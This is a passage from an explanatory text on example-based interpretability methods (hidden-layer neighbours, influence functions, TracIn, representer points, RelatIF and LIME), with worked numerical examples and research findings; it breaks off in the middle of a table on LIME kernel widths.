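The 12% means that the training data supports "cat" less well than it supports the correct label for 88 of the 100 calibration photographs. It is not the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Papernot and McDaniel measure confidence separately, as 1 minus the second-highest share. Confidence is 0.99 here, so "cat" is clearly the best label available. Someone who looked only at the third layer would have seen five cats and missed the weaker support for that label.

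In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, the method used 75 neighbours per layer and was about as accurate as the network alone. The method scored 99.1% on handwritten digits, 90.9% on house numbers and 93.6% on traffic signs, compared with 99.2%, 90.6% and 93.4% for the network. The two differed more on images that belonged to none of the network's classes. When the digit network was given letters, it assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. When the house-number network was given photographs of animals and vehicles, the figures were 52% and 15%. The method also revealed errors in the data, such as a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9.

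An input's neighbours can show where in the network a prediction goes wrong. Papernot and McDaniel altered images of digits slightly so that the network misclassified nearly all of them. In the early layers, many of the neighbours still had the correct label. Classifying the images by their neighbours' labels raised accuracy from 0.7% to 94.4% for one type of alteration. For another, accuracy reached only 16.8%, perhaps because those changes gave the images some real characteristics of the wrong digit.

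### Comparing contributions instead of activations

A layer also contains numbers that barely affect the prediction. For example, a network that distinguishes many kinds of scene may have a neuron that responds to grass. Two photographs taken on a lawn will have similar values for that neuron, even if the network doesn't use it to recognise cats.

Kenny and Keane's twin systems deal with this by comparing the neurons' contributions, as COLE does with input features. In their version for deep networks, described in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the predicted class. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) traces the idea of pairing a network with a case-based system to a Korean group that, from about 1999, relied on a network for accuracy and on similar cases for explanation. According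 to *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), a literature review found 21 earlier systems of this kind.

Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons, which respond to grass, whiskers and pointed ears and connect to the class "cat" with weights of 0, 2 and 1, respectively. A developer looks for the nearest neighbour of a new photograph among two training images.

| Photograph | Activations | Contributions to "cat" | Squared distance, activations | Squared distance, contributions |
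|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5, 2, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | – | – |
| A | 5, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 16 | 0 |

The nearest neighbour by activations is A, which shows the same lawn but no whiskers. The nearest by contributions is B, which has less grass but the same evidence for "cat". Real neurons rarely correspond to such clear features, so a developer usually can't name the features that the weights emphasise.

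Adding up contributions can count the same evidence twice. If a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, the two features carry much of the same information. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) tries to separate such overlapping effects. For tabular data, it runs each feature through the network alone, with the others set to their averages, and then removes the part of that feature's effect that the others could account for. For images, it treats the outputs of the last convolutional layer as the features. Each instance then has a list of contributions, and its neighbours are the training instances with the most similar lists.

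They tested this on photographs in 200 classes, with 100,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For each test image, they found the eight nearest training images and calculated the share whose label matched the network's prediction. This share averaged 65.4% when they compared images by ordinary activations and 71.3% when they used contributions. For one camel photograph that the network classified correctly, the four nearest images by contributions were all camels, whereas the nearest by activations included African elephants.

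Part of this gain probably comes from how the neighbours are chosen. Caicedo and colleagues calculate an image's contributions to the class that the network predicts for it, so the prediction helps to determine the neighbours, and images with the same prediction tend to be grouped together. The neighbours' more frequent agreement with the network doesn't alone show that they reveal more about how it reached its answer.

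### Networks that predict from instances

All of these methods add neighbours to a network that developers trained without them. Another option is to build the network so that it has to use them. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, keep most of an ordinary network but replace its last step. Instead of computing a score for each class, the model compares the new representation $h$ with the representation $h_i$ of every training instance and gives that instance a weight of

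$$w_i = e^{-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2}.$$

The probability of a class is the total weight of the training instances with that label, divided by the total weight of all training instances. Training adjusts the network's representations so that this weighted vote predicts the correct labels.

Suppose there are only three training instances, a cat, a dog and another cat, at squared distances of 0.25, 1 and 4. Their weights are about 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, so the probability of "cat" is $(0.78 + 0.02)/1.17$, or about 68%. If the new photograph were stranger and every squared distance were larger by 3, all the weights would shrink by the same factor. The probability would stay the same, but the total weight would fall from 1.17 to 0.06. Card and colleagues therefore measure a prediction's support by the total weight for the predicted class. For example, their model correctly classified a picture of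 wide-legged trousers, and the nearest training images looked similar, but the weights were low because the training set contained few trousers of that shape.

The change had little effect on accuracy. On eight of nine datasets of images, text and tables, the model scored within 0.3 percentage points of an ordinary network of the same size. On the ninth, which concerns types of forest cover, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. Each pass through the training data took about 50% longer.

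The complete explanation is too long to read because it lists every training instance with its weight. Card and colleagues tested how often the nearest few instances would give the same prediction as the whole list. With five neighbours, agreement was 97% for pictures of clothing, 84% for the titles of programming questions and 77% for forest cover. A short list can therefore misrepresent even a model that predicts from instances. A company that can't show its training data for privacy reasons can still report the weights and labels, but the user then can't see how the training instances resemble hers.

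ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), compares parts of images instead of whole images. During training, it learns a set of prototypes for each class and ties each one to a patch of a training image, such as the head of a particular bird. For a new photograph, it scores how closely each prototype matches some patch and combines the scores into a prediction. Its explanation shows the pairs of matching patches and how much each pair contributed to the prediction. This is more specific than showing a pair of whole photographs, because the user learns which part of the image the network matched. On photographs of birds and cars, ProtoPNet was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks.

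### Reasons the viewer cannot see

The main objection to this whole approach is that a network may place two instances close together for reasons the viewer can't see, as with the husky in the snow. Card and colleagues concede that it is still hard to explain why their model weights the training instances as it does.

Neighbours can leave the reason for a prediction unclear, as in one of Papernot and McDaniel's examples. A widely used network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had presented this as evidence of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to retrieve the ten nearest training images in the class "basketball". The images showed seven black players and three white ones, most of them with a ball in the air. They are therefore compatible with at least two explanations, the player's skin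 colour and the ball.

The researchers then cropped the ball out of the photograph, and the prediction changed to "racket". The new neighbours were all white tennis players, often dressed in white with an arm raised, on green lawns. The ball evidently mattered, although skin colour may have mattered too. The evidence for the ball's effect came from changing the photograph, while the neighbours only helped the researchers choose what to change.

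An explanation that marks the matching patches can still mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can differ from how similar the patches look to people. Imperceptible noise or ordinary image compression could change how strongly a patch matched a prototype. A user might therefore see a low score for patches that look alike, or a high score for patches that look nothing alike. One remedy is to train the network on altered copies of each image, so that it learns to treat the copies as similar. Nauta and colleagues instead measured how much colour, shape and texture each contribute to a match, so that the explanation can include the reason for it.

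For tabular data, *This part looks alike this* proposes highlighting the features that matter for both an instance and its nearest prototype. Prototypes here are a small selection of real training instances, which the method chooses using a distance based on shared leaves. It uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, to score each feature's contribution for the instance and for the prototype. It squares each score and divides the square by the sum of the squares, so that the results for each instance add up to 1. Finally, it multiplies each feature's two results and highlights the features whose product is above average.

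In an example about apple quality, ripeness accounts for 49% of the total for the instance and 48% for the prototype, giving a product of 0.234. Sweetness accounts for 11% and 45%, giving 0.049. The formula highlights these two features because their products exceed the average of 0.042 over all seven. The published table also highlights size, although its product is only 0.013. Highlighting shows the user which columns to compare, which helps with some of the difficulty people have reading long rows of numbers.

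But squaring the scores removes their signs, so the method could highlight acidity as something two apples have in common even if high acidity counted in favour of one and low acidity counted against the other. The researchers also used the importance scores to help choose the prototypes. In all 18 comparisons, this raised the accuracy of a model that predicts from the nearest prototype, but they picked the settings that gave the new version its highest accuracy. They leave to future work the question of whether the highlighting helps people.

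Comparing instances too close to the model's output can produce neighbours that only repeat the prediction. In the extreme case, two images would count as similar if the model gave them the same final probabilities, so any photograph classified as a cat with high confidence would be a neighbour of any other. Similarity in an early layer, by contrast, reflects colours and textures that later layers may discard.

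Caicedo and colleagues describe a photograph of a picket fence that their network called a space heater with 90% confidence. The four nearest training images by contributions were all space heaters, whose grilles resemble the slats of a fence. These neighbours fit how the network reached its answer, but they make a wrong answer look well supported. The nearest images by ordinary activations included two picket fences, which would have given a careful user reason to question the prediction.

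## Similarity as effect on training: gradients and influence

Comparing images in a network's hidden layers shows which training images lie near a new photograph, but not which ones led the network to recognise it. Some researchers therefore look for the training instances that shaped the prediction. Their best argument is that a model's parameters come from its training data, so only instances in that data can cause its predictions.

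Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, illustrate this with a deliberate fault. Their model predicted whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features and about 20,000 training patients. Only 24 were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the model's coefficients, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked children. But when Koh and Liang estimated how much each training patient had affected the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children left in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. The three who had returned pushed the model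 towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

A developer who sees those four children knows what went wrong and what data to collect. Searching by plain distance over 127 features could have returned adults with similar test results instead.

### Retraining without one instance

The direct way to measure an instance's effect is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. Statisticians have done this with linear models for decades, and the usual name is leave-one-out. It needs a loss $L(z, \theta)$, which is a number that measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is about instance $z$. If $\hat\theta$ are the parameters after training on everything and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters after training without instance $z_i$, the influence of $z_i$ on a test instance is

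$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

A positive number means the loss rises without $z_i$, so $z_i$ was helpful. To explain a prediction whose correct label is unknown, one can measure the loss against the predicted label.

In *Influential Instances*, Molnar also uses his 222 leave-one-out retrainings for the penguins to explain the prediction for a single penguin. He fits a small decision tree that predicts influence from the penguins' features, rather than listing the most influential penguins. The tree shows that heavy penguins with deep bills had the most effect on this prediction.

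The method works for any model, but it needs more computing time as the training set grows. Molnar calculates that if a model takes a day to train and has 1,000 training instances, the retraining takes almost three years.

Randomness in training makes more retraining necessary. Developers usually start a neural network from random parameters and feed it the data in random order, so two networks trained on the same data can make different predictions. One retraining isn't enough to separate the effect of deleting an instance from this variation. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out that the number of retrainings needed grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as many.

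Feldman and Zhang use a scheme that takes less computation. They train several thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. To estimate the influence of one instance, they compare the average test loss of the models that trained on it with the average for those that didn't. Every model can be used in the estimate for every instance, so 4,000 models were enough for the 60,000 handwritten digits. The result is the instance's average effect across models trained this way, so it may mislead a user who wants to know about one particular model.

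Leave-one-out can also miss the influence of duplicate instances, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a bank uses k-NN with k = 1, and the two borrowers closest to an applicant have identical records and both repaid, while the next closest defaulted. If the bank deletes either duplicate, the other becomes the nearest neighbor and the prediction stays the same. Each therefore has an influence of zero, although deleting both would change the prediction. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, addresses this by averaging an instance's effect over all possible subsets of the training data, including those that lack its duplicate. An exact calculation can require a model for every subset, and 30 instances have about a billion subsets.

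Real data contains few exact duplicates but many near-duplicates. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that deleting a group of related instances generally has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. A network may have learned about cats from a thousand photographs jointly, in which case no three of them can be the cause of a prediction.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

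Koh and Liang's alternative to retraining is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. It estimates what would happen if an instance had slightly more or less weight in training. The derivation uses two quantities from calculus:

- The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla L$, has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases.
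- The Hessian, $H$, is a table of the rates at which the entries of the gradient change. It measures how curved the loss is.

Training is like searching for the lowest point of a valley, where the height is the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. At the lowest point, the gradient of $R$ is zero. The same sideways push moves the parameters much farther in a wide valley than in a narrow one, where the curvature is higher.

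The derivation runs as follows:

1. Give instance $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$.
2. The gradient is zero at the new minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
3. Call the change in the parameters $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. For a small change, the gradient of $R$ moves by about $H\Delta$, which gives $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$.
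4. The old parameters were also at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$ and $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
5. Each instance has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The parameters then change by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
6. Multiplying this change by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated change in the test loss:

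$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Molnar introduces the idea with a researcher who stops ten people in the street to estimate a city's average income. Suppose nine of them earn 3 thousand a month and one earns 13 thousand. The mean is 4, which is the value of $\theta$ that minimises the average of $L = \frac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$. For the person who earns 13, the gradient is $\theta - z = 4 - 13 = -9$. The Hessian is 1, because $\theta - z$ rises by 1 whenever $\theta$ does. Step 5 therefore predicts that removing this person will change the mean by $-9/10 = -0.9$. The actual change is $-1$, because the other nine have a mean of 3.

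The estimate is too small because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight, and this person had a tenth of the total weight. For a mean of $n$ incomes, the estimate is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so with 1,000 people the error would be 0.1%.

The estimated effect on a loss can be less accurate. Suppose the test instance is someone who earns 5. Deleting the high earner raises the loss from $\frac{1}{2}(5-4)^2 = 0.5$ to $\frac{1}{2}(5-3)^2 = 2$, an increase of 1.5. Step 6 gives an increase of only $\frac{1}{10} \times (-1) \times (-9) = 0.9$, because it extends the loss in a straight line, but the real loss curves upwards.

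For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so inverting it is impractical. Koh and Liang approximate $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$ directly, without writing out the Hessian. They do this once for each test instance, then multiply the result by the gradient of every training instance. This takes far less computation than retraining, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note that it can still take several hours for a single prediction.

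The derivation assumes that the loss has a second derivative, and that it has a single lowest point, which training has reached. Logistic regression can meet these conditions. Neural networks usually violate the second assumption. The method doesn't apply to random forests, such as Molnar's penguin model, because they have no gradient.

### When a training step changes two outputs

The influence formula contains a measure of similarity, which is easiest to see in a simpler method. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, count two inputs as similar if a training step that changes the network's output for one also changes it for the other. If $f(x)$ is the output and developers adjust the parameters just enough to raise it by a small amount, the output for another input $x'$ rises by that amount times

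$$k(x, x') = \frac{\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2}.$$

For the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input itself. Let $x = (2, 0)$ and $x' = (1, 1)$. The smallest adjustment that raises the output for $x$ by 0.1 adds 0.05 to $w_1$. This raises the output for $x'$ by 0.05, so $k(x, x') = 0.5$. The smallest adjustment that raises the output for $x'$ by 0.1 adds 0.05 to both weights. This also raises the output for $x$ by 0.1, so $k(x', x) = 1$. Dividing the dot product of the gradients by both of their lengths gives the same value in both directions. That value is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, about 0.71 here.

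In a neural network, the gradient depends on every layer. Charpiat and colleagues show that, for a simple network, each entry in the gradient is one neuron's activation multiplied by the effect that the neuron it feeds into has on the output. These products resemble the contributions that Kenny and Keane compare, but they cover all the layers, so developers don't have to pick one. Charpiat and colleagues also prove that, for most simple networks with a single output, two inputs get the same output if their gradients have a cosine of 1.

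"Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective" was motivated by a network that learned to align maps of buildings with satellite photographs. The maps in the training data were badly misaligned, with a median error of 18 pixels. After three rounds of training the network and realigning the maps with it, the error was 3.5 pixels. The paper attributes this improvement to averaging, in which the errors of images that the network treats as similar cancel out because it can't fit them separately. If this is right, each prediction depends on many similar training instances.

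Charpiat and colleagues' measure does not use labels and applies to any two inputs, including ones outside the training set. It describes the effect of an extra training step on the current model, so a high score does not prove that one instance contributed to the prediction for the other.

To get from this measure to influence, one replaces the gradient of the output with the gradient of the loss, which is the same list multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the output. The product of two loss gradients therefore combines the similarity of the inputs with how wrong the model is about each one. The influence function then inserts the inverse Hessian between the two gradients:

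| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | $\nabla f(x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \nabla f(x)$ |
| Product of loss gradients | $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) \cdot \nabla L(z)$ |
| Influence of deleting $z$ | $\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$ |

Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training instances. If changing the parameters in some direction would increase the loss on many of them, the curvature in that direction is high, and an instance that pushes the parameters that way has little effect.

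The Hessian can reverse the sign of an instance's influence. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so without the Hessian every training 7 appears to help the model recognise every other 7. With the Hessian, many of the 7s are harmful. One of them was so different from the test image, by the model's measure, that training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7.

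Influential instances can also look nothing like the instance they explain. Koh and Liang compared two models that distinguish dogs from fish, both of which classified a picture of a clownfish correctly. The first was a kernel machine, which compares a new instance with stored training instances and adds up their weighted votes. Its influential images were mostly close to the picture in pixel values, and the fish helped the prediction while the dogs harmed it. The second was a large neural network, and some of its most helpful training images were dogs. A user shown one of those dogs as the reason for the label "fish" would probably be baffled, even if the explanation was correct.

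### Dividing a prediction among the training instances

Leave-one-out and its approximation measure how a prediction would change if a training instance were deleted. Other methods divide the prediction into one share for each training instance, much as the leaf weights divided the price of a car.

Yeh and co-workers' representer points do this for the last layer of a network. Developers often add a penalty to the loss that discourages large parameters, with a strength $\lambda$. At the minimum, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the training instances, so the last layer's parameters equal a weighted sum of the instances' representations $h_i$. The score for a new instance with representation $h$ is then

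$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, h_i \cdot h, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \hat y_i},$$

where the derivative is the rate at which the loss on instance $i$ changes with the model's output for it. An instance gets a large share if the model is still wrong about it and its representation resembles the new one.

An example's share can differ from the effect of deleting it. In the income example, suppose a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ pulls the estimate down from 4 to 2. The person who earns 13 has a share of $(13 - 2)/10 = 1.1$, and each of the other nine has a share of $(3 - 2)/10 = 0.1$, for a total of 2. Without the high earner, the estimate would fall by only 0.5, to 1.5, because the other nine shares would rise to about 0.17 each.

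Representer points are several orders of magnitude faster to compute than influence functions. However, developers may first have to train the last layer further until its loss reaches a minimum, and the method misses anything that happens in earlier layers. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that some attacks on the training data were visible only in the network's first layer. Yeh and co-workers later acknowledged that relying on the last layer gives worse results.

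TracIn, by Pruthi and co-workers, instead measures how the loss on a test instance changes during training. Suppose training uses one instance at a time and the test loss starts at 2.0. A step on a cat lowers the loss to 1.4, a step on a dog raises it to 1.5, and a step on a second cat lowers it to 0.9. The three instances get scores of 0.6, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to the total drop of 1.1. In practice each step uses a whole batch, so TracIn estimates each training instance's contribution from the dot product of its loss gradient and the test instance's loss gradient.

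The scores depend on luck, since two identical instances can have very different effects if one comes up early in training and the other late. Pruthi and co-workers therefore prefer a version that saves the parameters at several checkpoints and applies the same calculation to every training instance:

$$\sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step at checkpoint $t$. Identical instances now get identical scores. Using checkpoints also helps with instances that the network has learned well. Their loss is close to zero at the end of training, and so is their gradient, so a method that uses only the final parameters can overlook them. But the calculation assumes a simple training procedure, and most developers use faster ones that also take earlier steps into account.

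Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a more general claim. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network and consists of repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In each step, a training instance pushes the parameters in proportion to the network's error on it. The output $y$ for a new input $x$ then moves by that push multiplied by the gradient similarity of the two inputs at that moment. Adding up all the steps gives

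$$y = y_0 - \sum_i \int L'(y_i)\; \nabla y(x) \cdot \nabla y(x_i)\; dt,$$

where $y_0$ is the output for $x$ before training, $L'(y_i)$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output for instance $i$, and the integral runs over the course of training. Domingos calls the integral of the gradient products alone the "path kernel". He rewrites the sum as $\sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$, which has the form of a kernel machine with the path kernel as $K$.

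This would be a powerful argument for explaining networks by similar instances. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) remarks that when a kernel decreases with distance, the closest training samples are responsible for the output. Domingos says that path kernels identify the right space in which to look for these samples. Two inputs, such as two peaks of a sine wave, can be close in this space even when their raw values are far apart.

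However, the theorem is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps. Domingos considers it a good approximation for the small steps that developers use, but leaves open how far it holds for larger ones. He also notes that $a_i$ and $b$ depend on the new input $x$. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training instance has one fixed coefficient, so a user can look up how much it counts. In Domingos's version, a training photograph's coefficient changes with every new photograph. The sum also includes all the training instances, so the closest three may contribute only a small part of it.

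Domingos also argues that the theorem casts doubt on the common view that networks discover new representations of the data. That doesn't clearly follow, because the gradients in the formula depend on what the hidden layers compute, which changes during training.

### Why outliers come first

The most influential instances are often odd or mislabelled. In the income example, the person who earns 13 has the largest effect on the mean and therefore on every prediction based on it. This also happens in larger models because the size of the loss gradient depends on how wrong the model is. A product of two gradients can be large because they point the same way or because one of them is very long, and the gradient of a mislabelled instance is usually long.

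Influence is useful for finding labeling errors in training data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10% of the emails in a spam filter's training set, then simulated an inspector who checks emails in order of influence and corrects the wrong labels. Since the inspector had no test data, they ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss. This repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random.

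Influence is less useful for explaining a prediction. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a network on small colour photographs and found the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. The 50,000 choices included only 4,869 different images, and the network gave their recorded labels an average probability of 0.511. Many users would therefore see the same confusing images, even if they asked about different photographs.

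Their correction, RelatIF, divides an instance's influence by the size of its effect on the whole model:

$$\frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i)}{\lVert H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i) \rVert}.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and only the first matters for the test instance. Extra weight on an outlier would move the parameters by (6, 8), and extra weight on an ordinary instance would move them by (2, 0). The outlier has the greater influence, 6 against 2. Relative influence divides these values by the lengths of the movements, 10 and 2, which gives 0.6 for the outlier and 1 for the ordinary instance. RelatIF therefore ranks the ordinary instance first, because it considers the direction of an instance's effect on the parameters but not its size. On the colour photographs, RelatIF selected an average of 26,430 different images, and the average probability of their labels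 was 0.928.

Barshan and colleagues also retrained a model of handwritten digits without the top-ranked training instance for each of 100 test images. Removing the instances ranked highest by RelatIF changed the parameters and the training loss about a tenth as much as removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions.

This abandons part of the original argument. If the goal is to show what caused a prediction, the outlier is the right answer whenever it had the largest effect. Barshan and colleagues object that such examples don't inspire confidence in the model, but that objection is about plausibility. A better defence is that an instance which affects every prediction doesn't explain what is special about this one. If every applicant's prediction depends on the same misrecorded borrower, the bank should correct his record, but that record is a poor explanation of why one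 applicant's result differs from her neighbour's.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

Koh and Liang tested their estimates on a handwritten-digit network with only 2,616 parameters, small enough to retrain repeatedly. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, the estimated changes in the loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured by retraining.

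In another test, their network correctly classified 591 of 600 test images of dogs and fish. For each of the 591, they used influence to look for an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images that would reverse the prediction after retraining. They succeeded for 335. However, they retrained only the last layer, which amounts to logistic regression, where the theory works well.

Results for deep networks are much worse. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu et al., 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, using datasets that ranged from measurements of iris flowers to ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended on the penalty for large parameters and on the test instance, so a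 user can't assume that estimates will be accurate for one prediction because they were accurate for another.

Bae and co-workers replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). Hammoudeh and Lowd list the five reasons they give for the mismatch, of which three matter most:

- Retraining starts from new random parameters, but the influence function describes a small move from the current ones.
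- The Hessian of a deep network often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant to its diagonal, which holds the parameters closer to where they are.
- Developers usually stop training before the network reaches a minimum, so the gradient of the average loss, which step 4 sets to zero, isn't zero.

The other two are the straight-line approximation and errors in the numerical solution.

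Bae and co-workers conclude that influence functions and leave-one-out measure different things. Roughly, influence functions estimate how the existing network would change if developers removed the effect of one instance while keeping the network's predictions close to its current ones. The estimates of that change are accurate. This also helps to explain Koh and Liang's good result, because after deleting each image they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again.

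The reply is convincing as an account of what the method measures, and the new question is useful to someone who wants to understand or repair a particular network. But an accurate answer to Bae and co-workers' question wouldn't justify a bank in telling an applicant, "Without this borrower, our model would have refused you," because that is a claim about what the model would do if it were trained without the borrower.

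### Large language models

A large language model is trained on an enormous collection of documents to predict the next word or part of a word from the text before it. Tracing a prediction to those documents could, for example, reveal the source of a false statement. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to this task in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

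The cost of retraining makes the estimates hard to check for large models. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that only industrial developers can afford to train some of the largest models even once, so nobody can retrain them repeatedly, leaving out a different document each time. Researchers have to check the estimates by retraining smaller models instead, but results from Basu and co-workers give reason to doubt that a method that is accurate on a small network will also be accurate on a large one.

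Computing the estimates also requires shortcuts. Schioppa and co-workers made influence functions three to four orders of magnitude faster by keeping only the directions in which the loss is most curved, and used them on an image model with 300 million parameters. For language models, Yeh and co-workers adapted TracIn to use only the layer that turns words into lists of numbers. Even this layer has 23 million parameters in BERT-Base, a fairly small model, so they compare only the gradients of words that appear in both texts. As a result, two texts that make the same point in entirely different words get a score of zero.

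The problem of the twin borrowers is also likely to be severe, because a well-known fact can appear in thousands of documents and deleting one of them would hardly affect the model's answer. Measuring the influence of the whole group then makes more sense. Koh and co-workers tried this in 2019 by adding up the individual estimates for groups of related training instances. The totals tended to understate the true effect of deleting a group but ranked the groups in roughly the right order.

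## How far an explanation of one prediction reaches

Comparing instances by pixel distance, hidden layers or gradients can produce different neighbours, but each approach assumes that a model's behaviour around one instance is worth knowing. Sceptics doubt this. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the applicant with a credit score of 620 that the model predicts repayment for her and for borrower D, who has 630. An applicant with 600 would be wrong to expect the same result, but he couldn't learn that from the explanation.

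An explanation that is true of one instance can even be the reverse of the truth for another. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a k-NN model to separate one species of iris from two others. They explained each prediction by a gradient, the small change in the flower's measurements that would alter the predicted probability fastest. According to these explanations, *Iris setosa* differs from the target species because its petals are smaller, and *Iris virginica* because its petals are larger. Baehrens and colleagues consider this a reason to explain predictions one at a time, since opposite effects can cancel out in a summary of the whole model.

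Defenders can reply that a local explanation is meant to hold only in a neighbourhood, which is the instance and those near it. The sceptic's best argument is a dilemma about the size of that neighbourhood. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) point out in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that if it contains only the instance itself, the explanation is always correct but worthless, because it just repeats the prediction. If it contains every possible instance, the explanation has to replace the whole model. Someone has to choose any size in between, and the explanation may change with that choice.

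### Explaining with artificial neighbours

The best-known local explanation is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It generates its own neighbours, as follows:

1. Perturb: create artificial instances by randomly changing the features of the data.
2. Query: run the model on each artificial instance and record the prediction.
3. Weight: give each artificial instance a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real one.
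4. Fit: find a simple model, usually a linear formula with few features, that matches the weighted predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of model $f$ at instance $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the simple model, $z$ is an artificial instance, $z'$ is a simplified version of it (such as a list of which words are present), and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weights shrink.

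Molnar's chapter *LIME* applies the method to a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. For text, LIME creates neighbours by deleting random words, and here each neighbour's weight is the share of words that remain. In the five neighbours shown, the spam probability is 99% whenever "channel!" is present and 17% whenever it is missing. The fitted formula therefore gives that word a large weight and "visit" a weight of zero. For a harmless comment about the singer Psy, no deletion changed the predicted class, so every word got a weight of zero.

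The user sees only the weights of the words. She can't judge whether the neighbours resemble her instance, as she could with three photographs.

An explanation of one prediction can help reveal a general fault, as in an example from Ribeiro and colleagues. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it classified about 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that its prediction for one post relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The researchers learned that the problem was widespread only when they looked for "Posting" in the training data. It appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of the posts containing it were in the atheism class.

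### How wide is the neighbourhood?

The choice of kernel width can change the explanation completely. Suppose LIME explains the bank's prediction for the applicant with a score of 620, using five scores, with predicted repayment counted as 1 and predicted default as 0.

| Score | Model's prediction | Weight, σ = 5 | Weight, σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 610 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
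| 620 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 630 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 640 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

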